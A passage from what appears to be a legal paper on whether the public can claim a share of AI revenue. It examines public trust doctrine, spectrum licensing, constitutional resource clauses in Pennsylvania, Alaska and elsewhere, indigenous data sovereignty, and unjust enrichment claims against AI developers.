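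The difference between natural resources and written work still matters for incentives. A lake does not stop filling when the state rents out its bed, but people who write for a living may write less if the income goes to a public fund. Copyright deals with this by giving writers the income first and the public free use later. A trust that took the income from the start would have to answer the writers' objection. Huq writes about data that people generate in passing, and so did not have to address this.

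### Eldred and Golan

A federal court in Washington, D.C. considered a public trust claim about copyright in *Eldred v. Reno* (1999). A 1998 law had added twenty years to both existing and new copyrights, so books, films and songs that were about to enter the public domain stayed under copyright until 2019. Eric Eldred, who published old books online for free, sued together with reprint publishers, sellers of sheet music and film preservers. They argued, among other things, that extending existing copyrights violated the public trust. Their claim closely resembles the one about the Chicago harbor, since a legislature had given private parties longer control over something the public was about to receive, and the plaintiffs wanted a judge to cancel the extension.

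Judge June Green rejected Eldred's public trust claim in a single paragraph, writing that the doctrine "applies to navigable waters and not copyrights." Green gave no further reason and did not discuss the parks and dry sand to which state courts had extended the trust. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and a better-developed claim might deserve a longer answer. But Eldred asked for less than advocates of a public share in AI want, since he sought only to end a monopoly, not to collect money. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the copyright extension in 2003, addressing the Copyright Clause and free speech, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

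In *Golan v. Holder*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) came closer to saying who owns the public domain. To comply with an international copyright treaty, Congress had given copyright to many foreign works that had been in the public domain in the United States. Orchestras that had played Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf* for free now had to pay. Conductors, musicians and publishers sued, arguing that these works had "belonged to them" from the moment they entered the public domain.

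The challengers lost six to two, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Recopyright Law*. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that anyone may use the public domain, but that "no one, after the copyright term has expired, acquires ownership rights" in the works. A trust needs property that someone owns, but the Court described what property law calls open access, a freedom to copy works that no one owns.

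The decision is also hard to reconcile with a trustee's duty not to give the property away. Congress had taken works that everyone could use and given them to private owners, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed it. Nobody had argued the public trust doctrine in the case, so the ruling doesn't strictly prevent a state from declaring a trust over works whose copyright has expired. But it does reject the idea that the public already holds title to them.

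*Golan* offers some support for charging for what used to be free. The 1994 law gave some protection to people who had relied on the old rules. For example, someone who had already made a new work from a restored one could keep using the new work by paying reasonable compensation. So Congress can turn free use into paid use, with notice and a transition. But the money went to whoever owned the restored copyright, and the constitutional clause that Congress relied on lets it secure rights "to Authors", with no mention of securing them to the public at large.

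### Radio spectrum

Radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that phones and broadcasters use, is the best evidence that a government can treat an intangible resource as public and charge companies to use it. Under the Communications Act of 1934, American companies may use a frequency by license but may not own it. The federal government has auctioned licenses since 1994, raising more than $200 billion.

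Indian judges have expressly described the arrangement as a public trust. In January 2008 India's telecom ministry issued licenses that came with a claim to spectrum, at an entry fee set in 2001. The minister, A. Raja, had moved the application cutoff to an earlier date after hundreds of applications had come in, and had turned down the prime minister's suggestion to consider an auction. On the day the ministry gave its replies, applicants had 45 minutes to collect them. One of the winners, Swan, paid about 15 billion rupees for its licenses and soon transferred about 45 percent of its shares to a foreign company for more than 35 billion.

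In *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India* (2012), brought by an anti-corruption group and the politician Subramanian Swamy, India's Supreme Court held that natural resources belong to the people and that the state legally owns them as trustee. It counted spectrum as such a resource even though spectrum belongs to no particular country. The court canceled all 122 licenses and told the regulator to plan an auction. The ruling helps Huq because India had never acquired spectrum from anyone, and the court still treated the government as its trustee.

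The remedy is less helpful. The judges ordered Swan and two other companies that had sold shares to pay 50 million rupees each in costs, a tiny fraction of what the share sales had brought in, but did not order disgorgement. The public recovered the resource and the chance to sell it again at a better price, roughly what Illinois recovered in Chicago.

The ruling also seemed to require an auction for every natural resource. Lok Sabha's *Supreme Court Judgement on Natural Resources* (2012), a written answer to the lower house of India's parliament, records that the government withdrew its request for a review and asked the court to clarify the point. That September the Supreme Court of India (2012) replied that it would not judge whether auctions work better than other methods, but would strike down a policy so unfair that it breached the constitution's guarantee of equality. In *The Supreme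 Court on 2G*, an essay in the Indian magazine Seminar, the legal scholar Sudhir Krishnaswamy argues that the judges in the first case sacrificed sound reasoning to improve their image as fighters of corruption. The process before them was plainly crooked, though, so the case is a weaker guide to what a court would do about a resource that companies had used openly and without a license.

In February 2026 the court extended the trust further, in cases that arose when Aircel and other phone companies became insolvent. LiveLaw's *Telecom Spectrum Community Resource, IBC Can't Determine Its Ownership & Control* quotes the court's conclusion that spectrum cannot go through insolvency proceedings even if a company lists it as an asset in its accounts. The court also held that a company must pay what it owes the government before it can trade spectrum, which in effect puts the public ahead of the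 banks. Gupta (2026) objects that the judges confused the resource with the right to earn money from it. A mining company doesn't own the minerals in the ground, but creditors can normally claim the value of its lease.

Gupta's distinction matters even more for AI. A phone company's income depends directly on the frequencies it uses, and the public can end that income by withdrawing the license. A language model depends on chips, engineers and further training as well as its training text, and it keeps working after the developer deletes the text. Even if the public owned the text outright, it would need a further argument to claim the income from the model.

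Spectrum also differs from text in that its users can interfere with each other. If two stations transmit on the same frequency in the same place, neither gets through. Governments license spectrum because someone has to decide who may transmit, and whoever decides can charge. Two developers can train on the same encyclopedia without interfering with each other. On a related point, the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) to apply broadcasting's weaker free-speech protections to the internet because the internet, unlike the airwaves, is not scarce. A legislature could still require a license for training, but it could not justify the requirement by scarcity.

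### Data trusts and common heritage

The phrase "public data trust" can also mean an institution that collects data and negotiates on behalf of the people who produced it. Chan and colleagues propose one for a country with a large AI industry, such as the United States or Britain. It would scrape the web, accept voluntary contributions from people and platforms, and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. The money would go into funds for artists, other contributors and, eventually, workers who lose their jobs.

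Under the public trust doctrine, the trust exists because of the nature of the resource, and the state can't resign as trustee. The institution that Chan and colleagues describe would instead exist because a government founded it, and developers would owe it money because they had signed a contract. It would have to respect copyright and privacy law when it scraped the web, so its trust property would be an archive of copies of other people's work, without title to the work itself.

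The difficulty is getting developers to sign. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping would be infeasible and would harm research and archiving. They suggest a mix of regulation and incentives instead, and devote much of their effort to how the trust could check that a developer who has signed uses only its data. The trust would plant secret question-and-answer pairs in the collection, so that a model trained on it would give the planted answers. The developer would also submit saved copies of the model from different stages of training, with a record of the data used between them, and the trust would repeat selected parts of the training to see whether it got the same result. Finally, the company supplying the computers would confirm that the model on sale was the one the trust had checked.

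Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone can hide the planted pairs well enough, that a developer could train on both the trust's data and its own, and that repeating the training is expensive. All these checks also come after the developer has agreed to take part. If a developer can lawfully copy most of the same pages for free, it has little reason to pay for them, and the trust's bargaining power would come mainly from data that isn't on the open web. Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could force platforms to transfer their users' data to the trust. That might give the trust leverage, but many people would object to the forced transfer more than to the problem it was meant to solve.

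They also warned in 2023 that a trust would lose influence as models learned from text that other models had written, and advised setting one up early. The industry has since turned to virtual environments, which supports that advice.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, to be the common heritage of mankind. No state may own them, and all rights in them belong to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf by issuing contracts to mining companies and sharing out the benefits. This arrangement seems to suit training text better than a trust run by Illinois, because the people who wrote the text live all over the world.

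But the claim exists only because governments signed a treaty, and the United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, never joined. The treaty also covers minerals, which a mining company removes permanently. Governments were much more cautious when they used similar language about information. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome calls it the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense," and no authority collects royalties from the companies that study it.

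### The novel, the forum answer and the encyclopedia

The novel copied from a pirate site is the hardest of the three works to place in a public trust. The state could become trustee only by taking the copyright from its owner, who can already sue over the copying. A body like the one Chan and colleagues propose could represent authors who chose to join, and might get them better terms than they could get alone, but it would be selling their rights with their permission.

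Huq's proposal would partly cover the forum answer. Suppose the writer explains how to live with diabetes in Chicago and mentions a clinic, an employer and a street. These details, unlike the wording, may be personal data that the city could place in trust by ordinance, because the writer lives in Chicago and posted from there. If Chicago's residents had written a thousandth of a model's training text, and the city were able to collect that share of $10 billion in AI rents, it would receive $10 million, or less than $4 per resident. To protect privacy, a trustee might instead forbid all training on medical details, and would then collect nothing.

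No copyright prevents a public trust over the 1911 encyclopedia. But no state has ever held title to it, and after *Golan* the public doesn't own it either. If a court did recognize such a trust, the natural defendant would be someone who tried to restrict others' use of the encyclopedia, for instance by claiming exclusive rights in scans of its pages. A developer that copied it for training would be using it as any other member of the public may.

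## Constitutional clauses that declare resources common property

States have never held title to most of what language models train on, but voters can change that by amending a constitution. Blumm and Schwartz note that judges in several countries now base the public trust doctrine on constitutional text, and think this makes the doctrine more secure.

In the harbor and oyster cases, judges had to use royal grants and the terms of statehood to determine who owned the water. A constitutional clause can settle ownership by naming the resource and its owner. Some clauses also specify what happens to the revenue from the resource, which the judge-made doctrine barely addresses.

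### Pennsylvania's gas

Article I, section 27 of Pennsylvania's constitution makes the state's public natural resources "the common property of all the people, including generations yet to come." The state is the trustee and must "conserve and maintain" them. Loggers had stripped much of Pennsylvania by 1920, and coal mines had polluted its rivers. Voters added the section in May 1971 by 1,021,342 votes to 259,979.

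For more than forty years the section had little effect. A lower court had ruled that officials complied if they obeyed existing statutes, made a reasonable effort to limit damage and avoided harm that clearly outweighed the benefits. A dispute over money revived the trust provisions. The state had leased forest land for oil and gas since 1947, and a 1955 law reserved the income for conservation, recreation, dams and flood control. Those leases brought in $165 million over six decades. In 2008 the state leased 74,000 acres over the Marcellus Shale, a huge gas formation, and received more than $167 million in 2009 alone.

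Legislators short of money then took control of the royalties, and over the next five years changed the fiscal code to move $335 million into the general budget. The forest agency wanted to stop leasing while it studied the effects of drilling, but it leased another 65,000 acres in 2010 under pressure to raise money.

The Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation, an advocacy group, sued the state and the governor in 2012. The lower court sided with the state because it found no rule in section 27 about spending lease income. In *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania disagreed. Justice Donohue, writing for four of the six justices who took part, reasoned that "trustee" had a settled legal meaning in 1971, so ordinary Pennsylvania trust law applied. Under that law, when a trustee sells trust property, the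 money takes the property's place. The gas under the state forests was trust property, and the royalties were the price of that gas because they were monthly payments based on how much each well produced. The royalties were therefore trust corpus, and the state could spend them only on conserving and maintaining public natural resources.

The state replied that section 27 requires trust resources to benefit "all the people," and that balancing the budget does so. It also invoked the *Illinois Central* decision about the Chicago harbor. The majority answered that the harbor case did not concern the proceeds of a sale. Justice Baer, dissenting in part (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2017), would have applied the ordinary public trust doctrine as it stood in 1971 and upheld the spending laws. The foundation's victory thus depended on the constitutional wording and on the majority's decision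 to read it like a private trust deed.

The court struck down the two provisions on royalties and restored the older arrangement, under which the lease money went to the forest agency. The legislature could still use that money for other conservation programs, but if it moved the money to the general budget, it would probably have to account for how it spent it. The court did not order the state to repay the $335 million, and no gas company had to pay more.

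The 2017 decision left open how to treat rents and the large bonuses that companies pay on signing a lease. Trust law has usually treated rent as income that a trustee may pay out, because the owner still has the land when the lease ends. In *Pa. Envt Def. Found. v. Commonwealth* (2019), the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania allowed the state to treat a third of those payments as income. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania overturned that in July 2021, reasoning that future generations have the same claim as the present one. The American College of Environmental Lawyers (2021) described the decision as extending the 2017 holding. But the foundation lost its third challenge in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2022), when the Supreme Court let the legislature pay the forest agency's running costs out of lease money. A legislature can then cut the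 agency's tax funding by the same amount, and conservation may end up with no more money than before.

The distinction between rents and royalties complicates any attempt to copy section 27 for AI. Training does not use up the text, so a fee for training resembles rent on land more than payment for extracted gas. A trust over text would need a ruling like the one in 2021, or explicit wording, to keep the fee in the trust's corpus.

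The foundation could sue because the people are the beneficiaries and the trust provisions bind the state without any further law. Hawaii and Illinois also have environmental rights in their constitutions, but theirs expressly require legislation. It remains unsettled whether anyone can enforce section 27 against a private owner. In 1973 the state tried to stop the construction of an observation tower on private land beside the Gettysburg battlefield but lost, and the justices could not agree on whether the section applied without a statute. In the foundation's suit, the lower court dismissed some claims because the foundation had not also sued the gas companies that held the leases. A Pennsylvanian can therefore force the state to spend royalties properly, but this does not entitle anyone to a share of the drillers' profits.

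### Alaska's oil and its dividend

The natural resources article of Alaska's constitution reserves fish, wildlife and waters in their natural state "to the people for common use." It requires the legislature to develop the resources that belong to the state, including oil under state land, "for the maximum benefit of its people." The article does not entitle residents to payments.

The framers of Alaska's constitution considered it a "fiscal evil" to reserve revenue for fixed purposes, and prohibited it. Alaskans therefore had to amend the constitution in 1976 to save part of their oil money. The amendment requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar receipts into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but cannot spend it without a further amendment. The income goes to the general budget "unless otherwise provided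 by law."

The Alaska Permanent Fund began with $734,000, according to a review by the corporation that manages it (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026). In September 2026, the corporation reported that the fund's audited value on June 30 was $91.9 billion, including $59.4 billion of principal.

Alaska's yearly dividend comes from ordinary legislation. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, paid people more the longer they had lived in the state, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down for denying newer residents equal protection. Equal payments of $1,000 began in 1982. A formula in state law then set aside 21 percent of the fund's income over five years and gave half of that to residents. The residents' half came to about $1.362 billion for 2016, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that, and each eligible resident received $1,022.

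State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" had let the legislature permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, out of reach of a veto. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the amendment exempts money going into the fund from the ban on reserved revenue, but not money coming out. The justices found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to grant such a sweeping power. The dividend must therefore "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" do. Residents cannot compel the state to pay it, even when a statute sets out the formula.

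The legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017. The 2024 dividend was $1,702, including a one-time energy payment, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The 2025 dividend was $1,000, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). Sabbatini, a reporter at the Juneau Independent, notes that this was the lowest dividend ever after inflation. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives $1,200, of which $200 was energy relief. The House wanted to spend $992.4 million on the 2026 dividend, enough for about $1,500 each, but the Senate replaced this with $674.1 million, according to budget tables from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division.

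The size of the fund has not protected the dividend, because the state relies on the same money. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Fund*, the state may withdraw up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. That comes to $4 billion for the current budget year and provides more than 66 percent of general revenue. The $1,000 dividend takes about a sixth of the withdrawal. As oil revenue fell, the fund became the state's main source of income, so paying residents now leaves less for schools and roads. The amendment protects the principal, so a resident who sued to stop the legislature from spending the principal would have a much better case than Wielechowski did.

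### An owner's royalty and a tax

Governor Jay Hammond's proposal for the Alaskan amendment would have saved 10 percent of mineral receipts, including production taxes. The version voters ratified raised the share to 25 percent and excluded those taxes. A royalty is a charge for taking an owner's property, so the owner must have title, whereas a government can impose a tax no matter who owns the property.

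Suppose two wells each produce $10 million of gas, one in a state forest and the other on a private farm. At a 12.5 percent royalty, the state receives $1.25 million from the first well and nothing from the second, where the royalty goes to the farmer. A 5 percent production tax would bring the state $500,000 from each well.

A government can collect both royalties and taxes on the same resource. In *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let a tribe in New Mexico tax companies that already paid it royalties on oil and gas from its land. The companies argued that they owed the tribe only the royalties. The Court held that the tribe had leased the land as its owner but taxed as a government, and that it did not give up its power to tax by leasing the land.

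A royalty, unlike a tax, depends on who owned the resource. Section 27 of Pennsylvania's constitution applied to the state's royalties because they were payment for something the people owned, and the same argument would not apply to a tax on private wells. People who call AI revenue "the public's" are asking for a royalty, but almost everything they propose, including a levy on AI companies' sales, works as a tax.

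A constitution can also require a state to save tax revenue. In 1976 Montana's voters approved an amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's tax on mined coal into a trust fund, and at least half from 1980. Spending the principal takes a three-quarters vote of each house of the legislature. Montana could tax the coal without owning it, and the federal government owned much of it. This is a better model for AI than Alaska's because it avoids the question of who owns the resource.

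### Nations and peoples as owners

In countries where the nation owns the minerals, the state has title before any company arrives. Article 27 of Mexico's 1917 constitution gives the nation direct ownership of minerals and petroleum, and companies can extract them only on the government's terms. A 2013 amendment added a petroleum fund, with the central bank as trustee, to receive the state's income from oil contracts. The amendment expressly excludes taxes from the fund, a distinction Alaskans also made.

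Bolivia's 2009 constitution makes natural resources the property of the Bolivian people, with the state as administrator. Its list of natural resources includes the electromagnetic spectrum, so the category isn't limited to things that can be dug up. Ecuador's 2008 constitution goes further on revenue by requiring that the state's share of the benefits from nonrenewable resources be at least as large as that of the company extracting them. Of the clauses discussed here, this is the closest to what advocates of a public share in AI want, but it depends on the state's ownership of the minerals.

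Public ownership alone doesn't guarantee payment. Article 10 of Ireland's 1937 constitution gives the state ownership of all natural resources, subject to lawful private rights. In 1987 the Irish government stopped charging royalties on offshore oil and gas to attract exploration. The constitution did not prevent this, because Article 10 has no rule for the proceeds.

India's Article 39(b) is the broadest of these clauses. It directs the state to distribute "the material resources of the community" to serve the common good, and does not mention nature. In the 1970s Justice Krishna Iyer read it to cover everything that meets material needs, even a privately owned car. The Supreme Court of India rejected that reading by eight to one in *Property Owners Association & Ors. v. State of Maharashtra & Ors* (2024), according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Nature of private property*. Chief Justice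 Chandrachud, writing for seven of the nine judges, held that some private resources qualify, depending on their nature, their scarcity, their effect on the community's well-being and the consequences of concentrating them in private hands. Examples include forests, minerals and spectrum. Justice Dhulia dissented and would have left the choice of resources to the legislature.

Training data fits the scarcity criterion poorly, but it fits the well-being criterion better and perhaps the concentration criterion too. A platform's private store of messages might qualify, and so might the computing capacity that AI depends on. But Article 39(b) is one of the constitution's directive principles, which guide lawmakers and which nobody can enforce in court. The Supreme Court of India stressed that it is not a source of legislative power either. Another article protects laws that carry out Article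 39(b) from challenges based on equality and certain freedoms, so if India's parliament made AI companies contribute to a public fund, the government could use Article 39(b) to defend that law. Without such a law, no citizen could use the article to demand a payment.

### Could any existing wording reach data?

The drafters of section 27 removed an early list of resources (air, waters, fish, wildlife and public lands) so that judges would not treat it as complete. They also added the word "public" to exclude purely private property, although one sponsor, Representative Kury, thought the trust would still cover private resources in which the public has an interest. A lawyer could try to build on Kury's remark, but Pennsylvania's judges read the constitution as voters understood it when they adopted it, and voters in 1971 are very unlikely to have thought of an encyclopedia as a natural resource.

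The other clauses have a similar problem. Alaska's amendment lists mineral receipts. Mexico's Article 27 covers physical resources, and Bolivia's list is longer but also consists of physical things and forces.

An Irish case about buried treasure comes closer. In 1980 Michael Webb and his son found a silver chalice and other early Christian objects at Derrynaflan, in County Tipperary. In *Webb v. Ireland* (1987) the Irish Supreme Court held that important antiquities with no known owner belong to the state because the state is sovereign. The court thus found a public owner for something people had made, even though the makers had been dead for a thousand years. A work whose copyright has expired is also a human creation without an owner. The comparison breaks down because anyone may copy an old encyclopedia, while the chalice is a single object.

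Constitutions that mention data mostly protect individuals. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain recordings. These rights let people refuse the use of their data or demand its deletion, but they don't make the data common property.

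### Knowledge that belongs to a people

Constitutions that recognize collective rights in knowledge give those rights to particular communities. Bolivia's recognizes indigenous peoples' collective intellectual property in their knowledge, and Ecuador's bans the appropriation of collective knowledge. Article 11 of Kenya's 2010 constitution requires parliament to pass laws ensuring that communities receive "compensation or royalties for the use of their cultures and cultural heritage," and Kenya passed such a law in 2016. This is good evidence that a constitution can attach a royalty to something intangible, though doing so still took legislation, and the communities are bounded groups, unlike the public at large.

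Courts have struggled to create such rights on their own. In a 1998 Australian case, a company copied a painting by the Aboriginal artist Johnny Bulun Bulun onto fabric. The artist's clan, the Ganalbingu, claimed an interest in the copyright because the painting depicted their sacred knowledge. The judge held that the copyright statute did not allow communal ownership. But he found that the artist owed the clan a duty to act against infringers, so the clan could have gone to court if the artist had failed to act.

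Māori claims to data rest on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. In the Māori text, the Crown guaranteed the chiefs' authority over their lands, their villages and all their *taonga*, or treasured possessions. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, argues that data from or about Māori people, language and places is a living taonga that Māori should govern. In a 2021 report on a Pacific trade agreement, the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the treaty, accepted that the Māori knowledge system is a taonga and that rules on digital trade could endanger it. But the tribunal can usually only make recommendations, and New Zealand's courts enforce the treaty mainly where a statute refers to it.

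Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has relied on contracts and physical control of its recordings. In 2018 it recorded about 310 hours of people reading Māori sentences aloud, enough to build its own speech recognition software. It refused to sell the recordings, and it offers its work under a license that reserves the benefits for Māori. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, on about 1,400 hours of audio labeled as Māori, gathered from the internet. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori speakers, but the Treaty of Waitangi gave it no claim that a court would enforce against an American company.

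Negotiation has achieved more. Māori had long argued that radio spectrum was also a taonga, and in 2022 the government agreed to allocate 20 percent of future national commercial mobile spectrum to a Māori body at no cost. The deal works because the state controls access to spectrum, whereas it does not control access to web pages.

Indigenous claims over data may conflict with the case for public ownership as well as strengthen it. If New Zealand declared all data the common property of its people, with the government as trustee, it would take authority over Māori data away from Māori. Many indigenous groups put consent ahead of payment, and a general fund that paid everyone the same would give them neither control nor recognition.

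### What an amendment would have to state

The Pennsylvania and Alaska cases are a fair guide to drafting a clause for AI. The clause would need to name an owner, such as the people of the state, and a resource that the state can claim without taking someone's copyright, which rules out most public data. It would also have to define who owes the payment and which act triggers it, such as training a model, selling access to it or answering a question.

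The rate needs a base that companies can't easily reduce. A gas royalty depends on output, which a meter records. A share of AI rents would be closer to the principle, but companies could shrink it much more easily. A developer with $100 million in sales and $10 million in rent would pay $2 million under either a 2 percent charge on sales or a 20 percent charge on rent. If competition then cut its sales to $90 million and wiped out the rent, it would still owe $1.8 million under the sales charge, despite having no surplus to share.

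Residents have an enforceable right to a dividend only if the constitution itself requires the payment, without yearly approval by the legislature or the governor. Wielechowski lost because Alaska's constitution left the payment to "law." The clause must also say whether residents can sue, and whether they can sue companies as well as the state. After half a century, Pennsylvania's courts still disagree about whether residents can sue companies.

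A declaration of common ownership adds little to an amendment that separately sets out the liability, the rate and the payment. Montana taxes coal without claiming to own it. In the United States, the declaration could even do harm by raising the takings objection that a tax normally avoids. It does give judges a reason to treat the money as trust corpus, as in Pennsylvania, but drafters could create a trust over the money directly. Federal copyright law could also displace a state amendment, because the amendment is still state law.

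### The novel, the post and the encyclopedia under these clauses

No existing clause makes the pirated novel common property. Section 27 covers only public resources, and Ireland's Article 10 leaves lawful private interests intact. Even under India's broad wording, a single novel would hardly count as a resource of the community, and the state would have to acquire it lawfully from its owner before distributing any benefit.

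Like the novel, the forum answer about diabetes is not common property. But if the writer had described a Kenyan community's traditional treatment, that community might have a claim to compensation under Kenyan law against a user it could bring before a Kenyan court. The rest of the public, who had no part in developing the treatment, would have no claim.

A state could amend its constitution to declare that works out of copyright, such as the 1911 Encyclopaedia Britannica, belong to its people, and charge developers for training on them. A developer could avoid the charge by training in another state.

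## Unjust enrichment and the public as claimant

A claim in unjust enrichment lets a person recover a benefit that someone else gained at that person's expense and has no legal ground to keep. It requires no constitutional amendment or declaration that a resource belongs to the people. It can be brought directly against a company, whereas the public trust and the constitutional clauses mostly bind governments. Writers, artists and internet users have already pleaded it against AI developers.

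### What a claimant has to show

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, break an unjust enrichment claim into three parts. The defendant must have gained something, the gain must have come at the claimant's expense, and keeping it must be unjust. For example, if a customer pays a $200 plumbing bill twice, the plumber has done nothing wrong but must return the second $200, because the customer no longer owed it. Courts also usually order the return of money paid for a purpose that later failed, such as a deposit on a hall that burns down before the wedding.

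Gains from a wrong follow a different rule. Suppose the plumber takes the customer's van without asking while the customer is on vacation and makes a $900 profit with it over a weekend. Renting a van would have cost $150, and the customer lost nothing. If the plumber knew he had no right to the van, a court can order disgorgement of the whole $900, so that taking things doesn't pay better than renting them. If he honestly believed he had permission, he would normally owe only the $150.

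A claimant who wants a share of an AI company's profit generally has to prove that the company committed a wrong. Without that proof, a court would normally award no more than the value of what the company received, and the company would owe that sum whether it earned rents or lost money.

American courts disagree on whether unjust enrichment is a claim in its own right. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, report that California's supreme court has treated it as one, while the federal appeals court that covers California has called it a request for restitution under an implied contract. Courts in England and other Commonwealth countries generally accept it as an independent claim.

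### Benefits that nobody has to pay for

People often benefit from one another without owing anything. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan give the example of a homeowner whose security cameras also deter burglars next door. Lawyers call this an incidental benefit. The neighbors owe nothing for it because the homeowner wanted the cameras anyway and has full use of them, and the neighbors never agreed to buy security. As an English judge wrote in 1886, "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs." Without this rule, a shopkeeper could bill a café that opened next door to attract his customers, and authors could bill every reader who profited from an idea in their books.

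Emergencies are an exception. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can charge the usual fee, even if the treatment fails, because the patient could not agree to anything, almost anyone would have agreed if asked, and doctors don't normally work for free. A passerby without medical training who helps gets no fee, because courts assume that the passerby meant to help for free.

English judges interpret "at the expense of" strictly. In *Investment Trust Companies v. HMRC* (2017), investment funds had paid their managers tax they did not owe on the managers' fees, and the managers had passed most of it on to the government. The UK Supreme Court rejected the funds' direct claim against the government because a claimant must normally have lost something by providing a benefit directly to the defendant.

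German law also covers benefits that nobody gave the defendant. If a defendant uses something that the law reserves for the claimant, the claimant can demand the usual price, even if the claimant lost no money and the defendant was not at fault. Under this rule, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1956 that the actor Paul Dahlke could claim an actor's normal fee after advertisers used a photograph of him on a motor scooter without his consent.

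A writer whose blog an AI company copied would struggle under the English test, because the writer didn't give the company anything and still has the blog. The German test is more promising because it doesn't require a loss, but the writer would have to show that the law reserves the right to train on the blog for its author. Under the European rule on automated copying, the writer of an open blog has that right only if they have opted out. The German claim therefore covers roughly the same works as a copyright suit. It would not cover an encyclopedia from 1911, because nobody has the exclusive right to use it.

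### Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's case for a fair price

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want to avoid two results of copyright law that they consider disastrous. If training infringes copyright, injunctions and large fixed damages could end it. If training is fair use, authors get nothing and may stop writing the material that future models need. Under their proposal, companies could train on any work but would have to pay a fair price for it.

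They divide the making of a model into three stages. A company copies works into a dataset, trains a model on it, and lets people generate output. They leave the copying and the output to copyright law. Training, in their view, neither copies a work nor creates a new version of it, so it infringes nothing and the company's gain from it isn't wrongful. But the company has no right to the gain either, because it hasn't paid and authors never gave their work away for this purpose. The company therefore has to pay even though it did nothing wrong, like the patient who fainted and still has to pay the doctor.

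The claim that training involves no copying is the weakest part of the argument. Training a model repeatedly loads the works into a computer's memory. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, point out that a federal appeals court held in 1993 that loading software into memory makes a copy. The judge who found fair use in the authors' case against Anthropic also treated the copies used for training as copies. If training is copying, copyright law governs payment, and the choice is again between everything and nothing.

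As a fallback, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan suggest that judges who find infringement could order the company to pay a fair price rather than shut its model down. This is more realistic than their main proposal, since American judges may already refuse an injunction and award the copyright owner money instead. But it would help only authors whose copyrights a company had infringed.

The comparison with the doctor is also strained. A doctor works for the patient, whereas a novelist wrote for readers, perhaps decades before the model existed. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan answer that the company receives the authors' labor rather than any particular result, just as the patient receives treatment and not a guarantee of survival. On this view, a court would not have to ask which works a model used or how much each one contributed, but people could then claim for works the company never used, while a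 doctor can bill only the patients he treated.

They are more convincing when they argue that authors did not waive payment. Other people uploaded many of the works without permission. An author who publishes for readers has not obviously agreed to a commercial use that may put the author out of work, and few people could have foreseen such a use when most of the text appeared. Nor did authors force a benefit on AI companies, like someone who washes a stranger's car and then demands money, because the companies sought out the text.

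But waiver does not fully explain why people owe nothing for incidental benefits. The neighbors would owe nothing for the security cameras even if the homeowner had never considered that they might benefit. Someone who learned to program from forum answers and then built a valuable company owes nothing to the people who wrote them, even if none of those people foresaw this. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that authors accept that other people will learn from their work, but never accepted that machines would absorb all of it and compete with them. The difference in scale is real and may be a good reason for legislators to act, but it is a weaker reason for a judge to find a debt, because the programmer may well also compete with the people who taught him.

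The proposal offers the general public very little. Since courts presume that amateurs help for free, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan expect AI companies to owe much less, if anything, to people who write personal blogs than to professional authors and reporters. They count this as an advantage because it keeps the number of claims manageable.

The payment would be the price the two sides would have agreed on, and Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan say it must be low enough for training to continue. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title to let a technology company train on their books for three years, which gives some idea of such a price. A fee like that is a cost of making the model rather than a share of AI rents.

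### Li and Lee's case for the company's gain

Li and Lee reach a similar conclusion through English law, using questions that the legal scholar Peter Birks helped establish. They argue that an AI company gains by avoiding license fees and getting a better model. This gain comes at the expense of the data's owners, who lose those fees and may lose customers to the model's output. The gain is unjust if the owners did not consent or acted by mistake, for instance by accepting a platform's terms without understanding that the platform would train AI on their posts. The company can then raise any defenses.

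A lost fee is only a loss if the owner had a right to charge it. Novelists whose books a company took from a pirate site did have that right. For openly available text in the United States, whether the owner had it depends on fair use, and Li and Lee accept that a finding of fair use could defeat an unjust enrichment claim as well as a copyright claim. They write that American judges had not yet indicated their view, but the judge in the Anthropic case found fair use in June 2025. Another federal judge in California did too that month, while warning that such copying would often be illegal.

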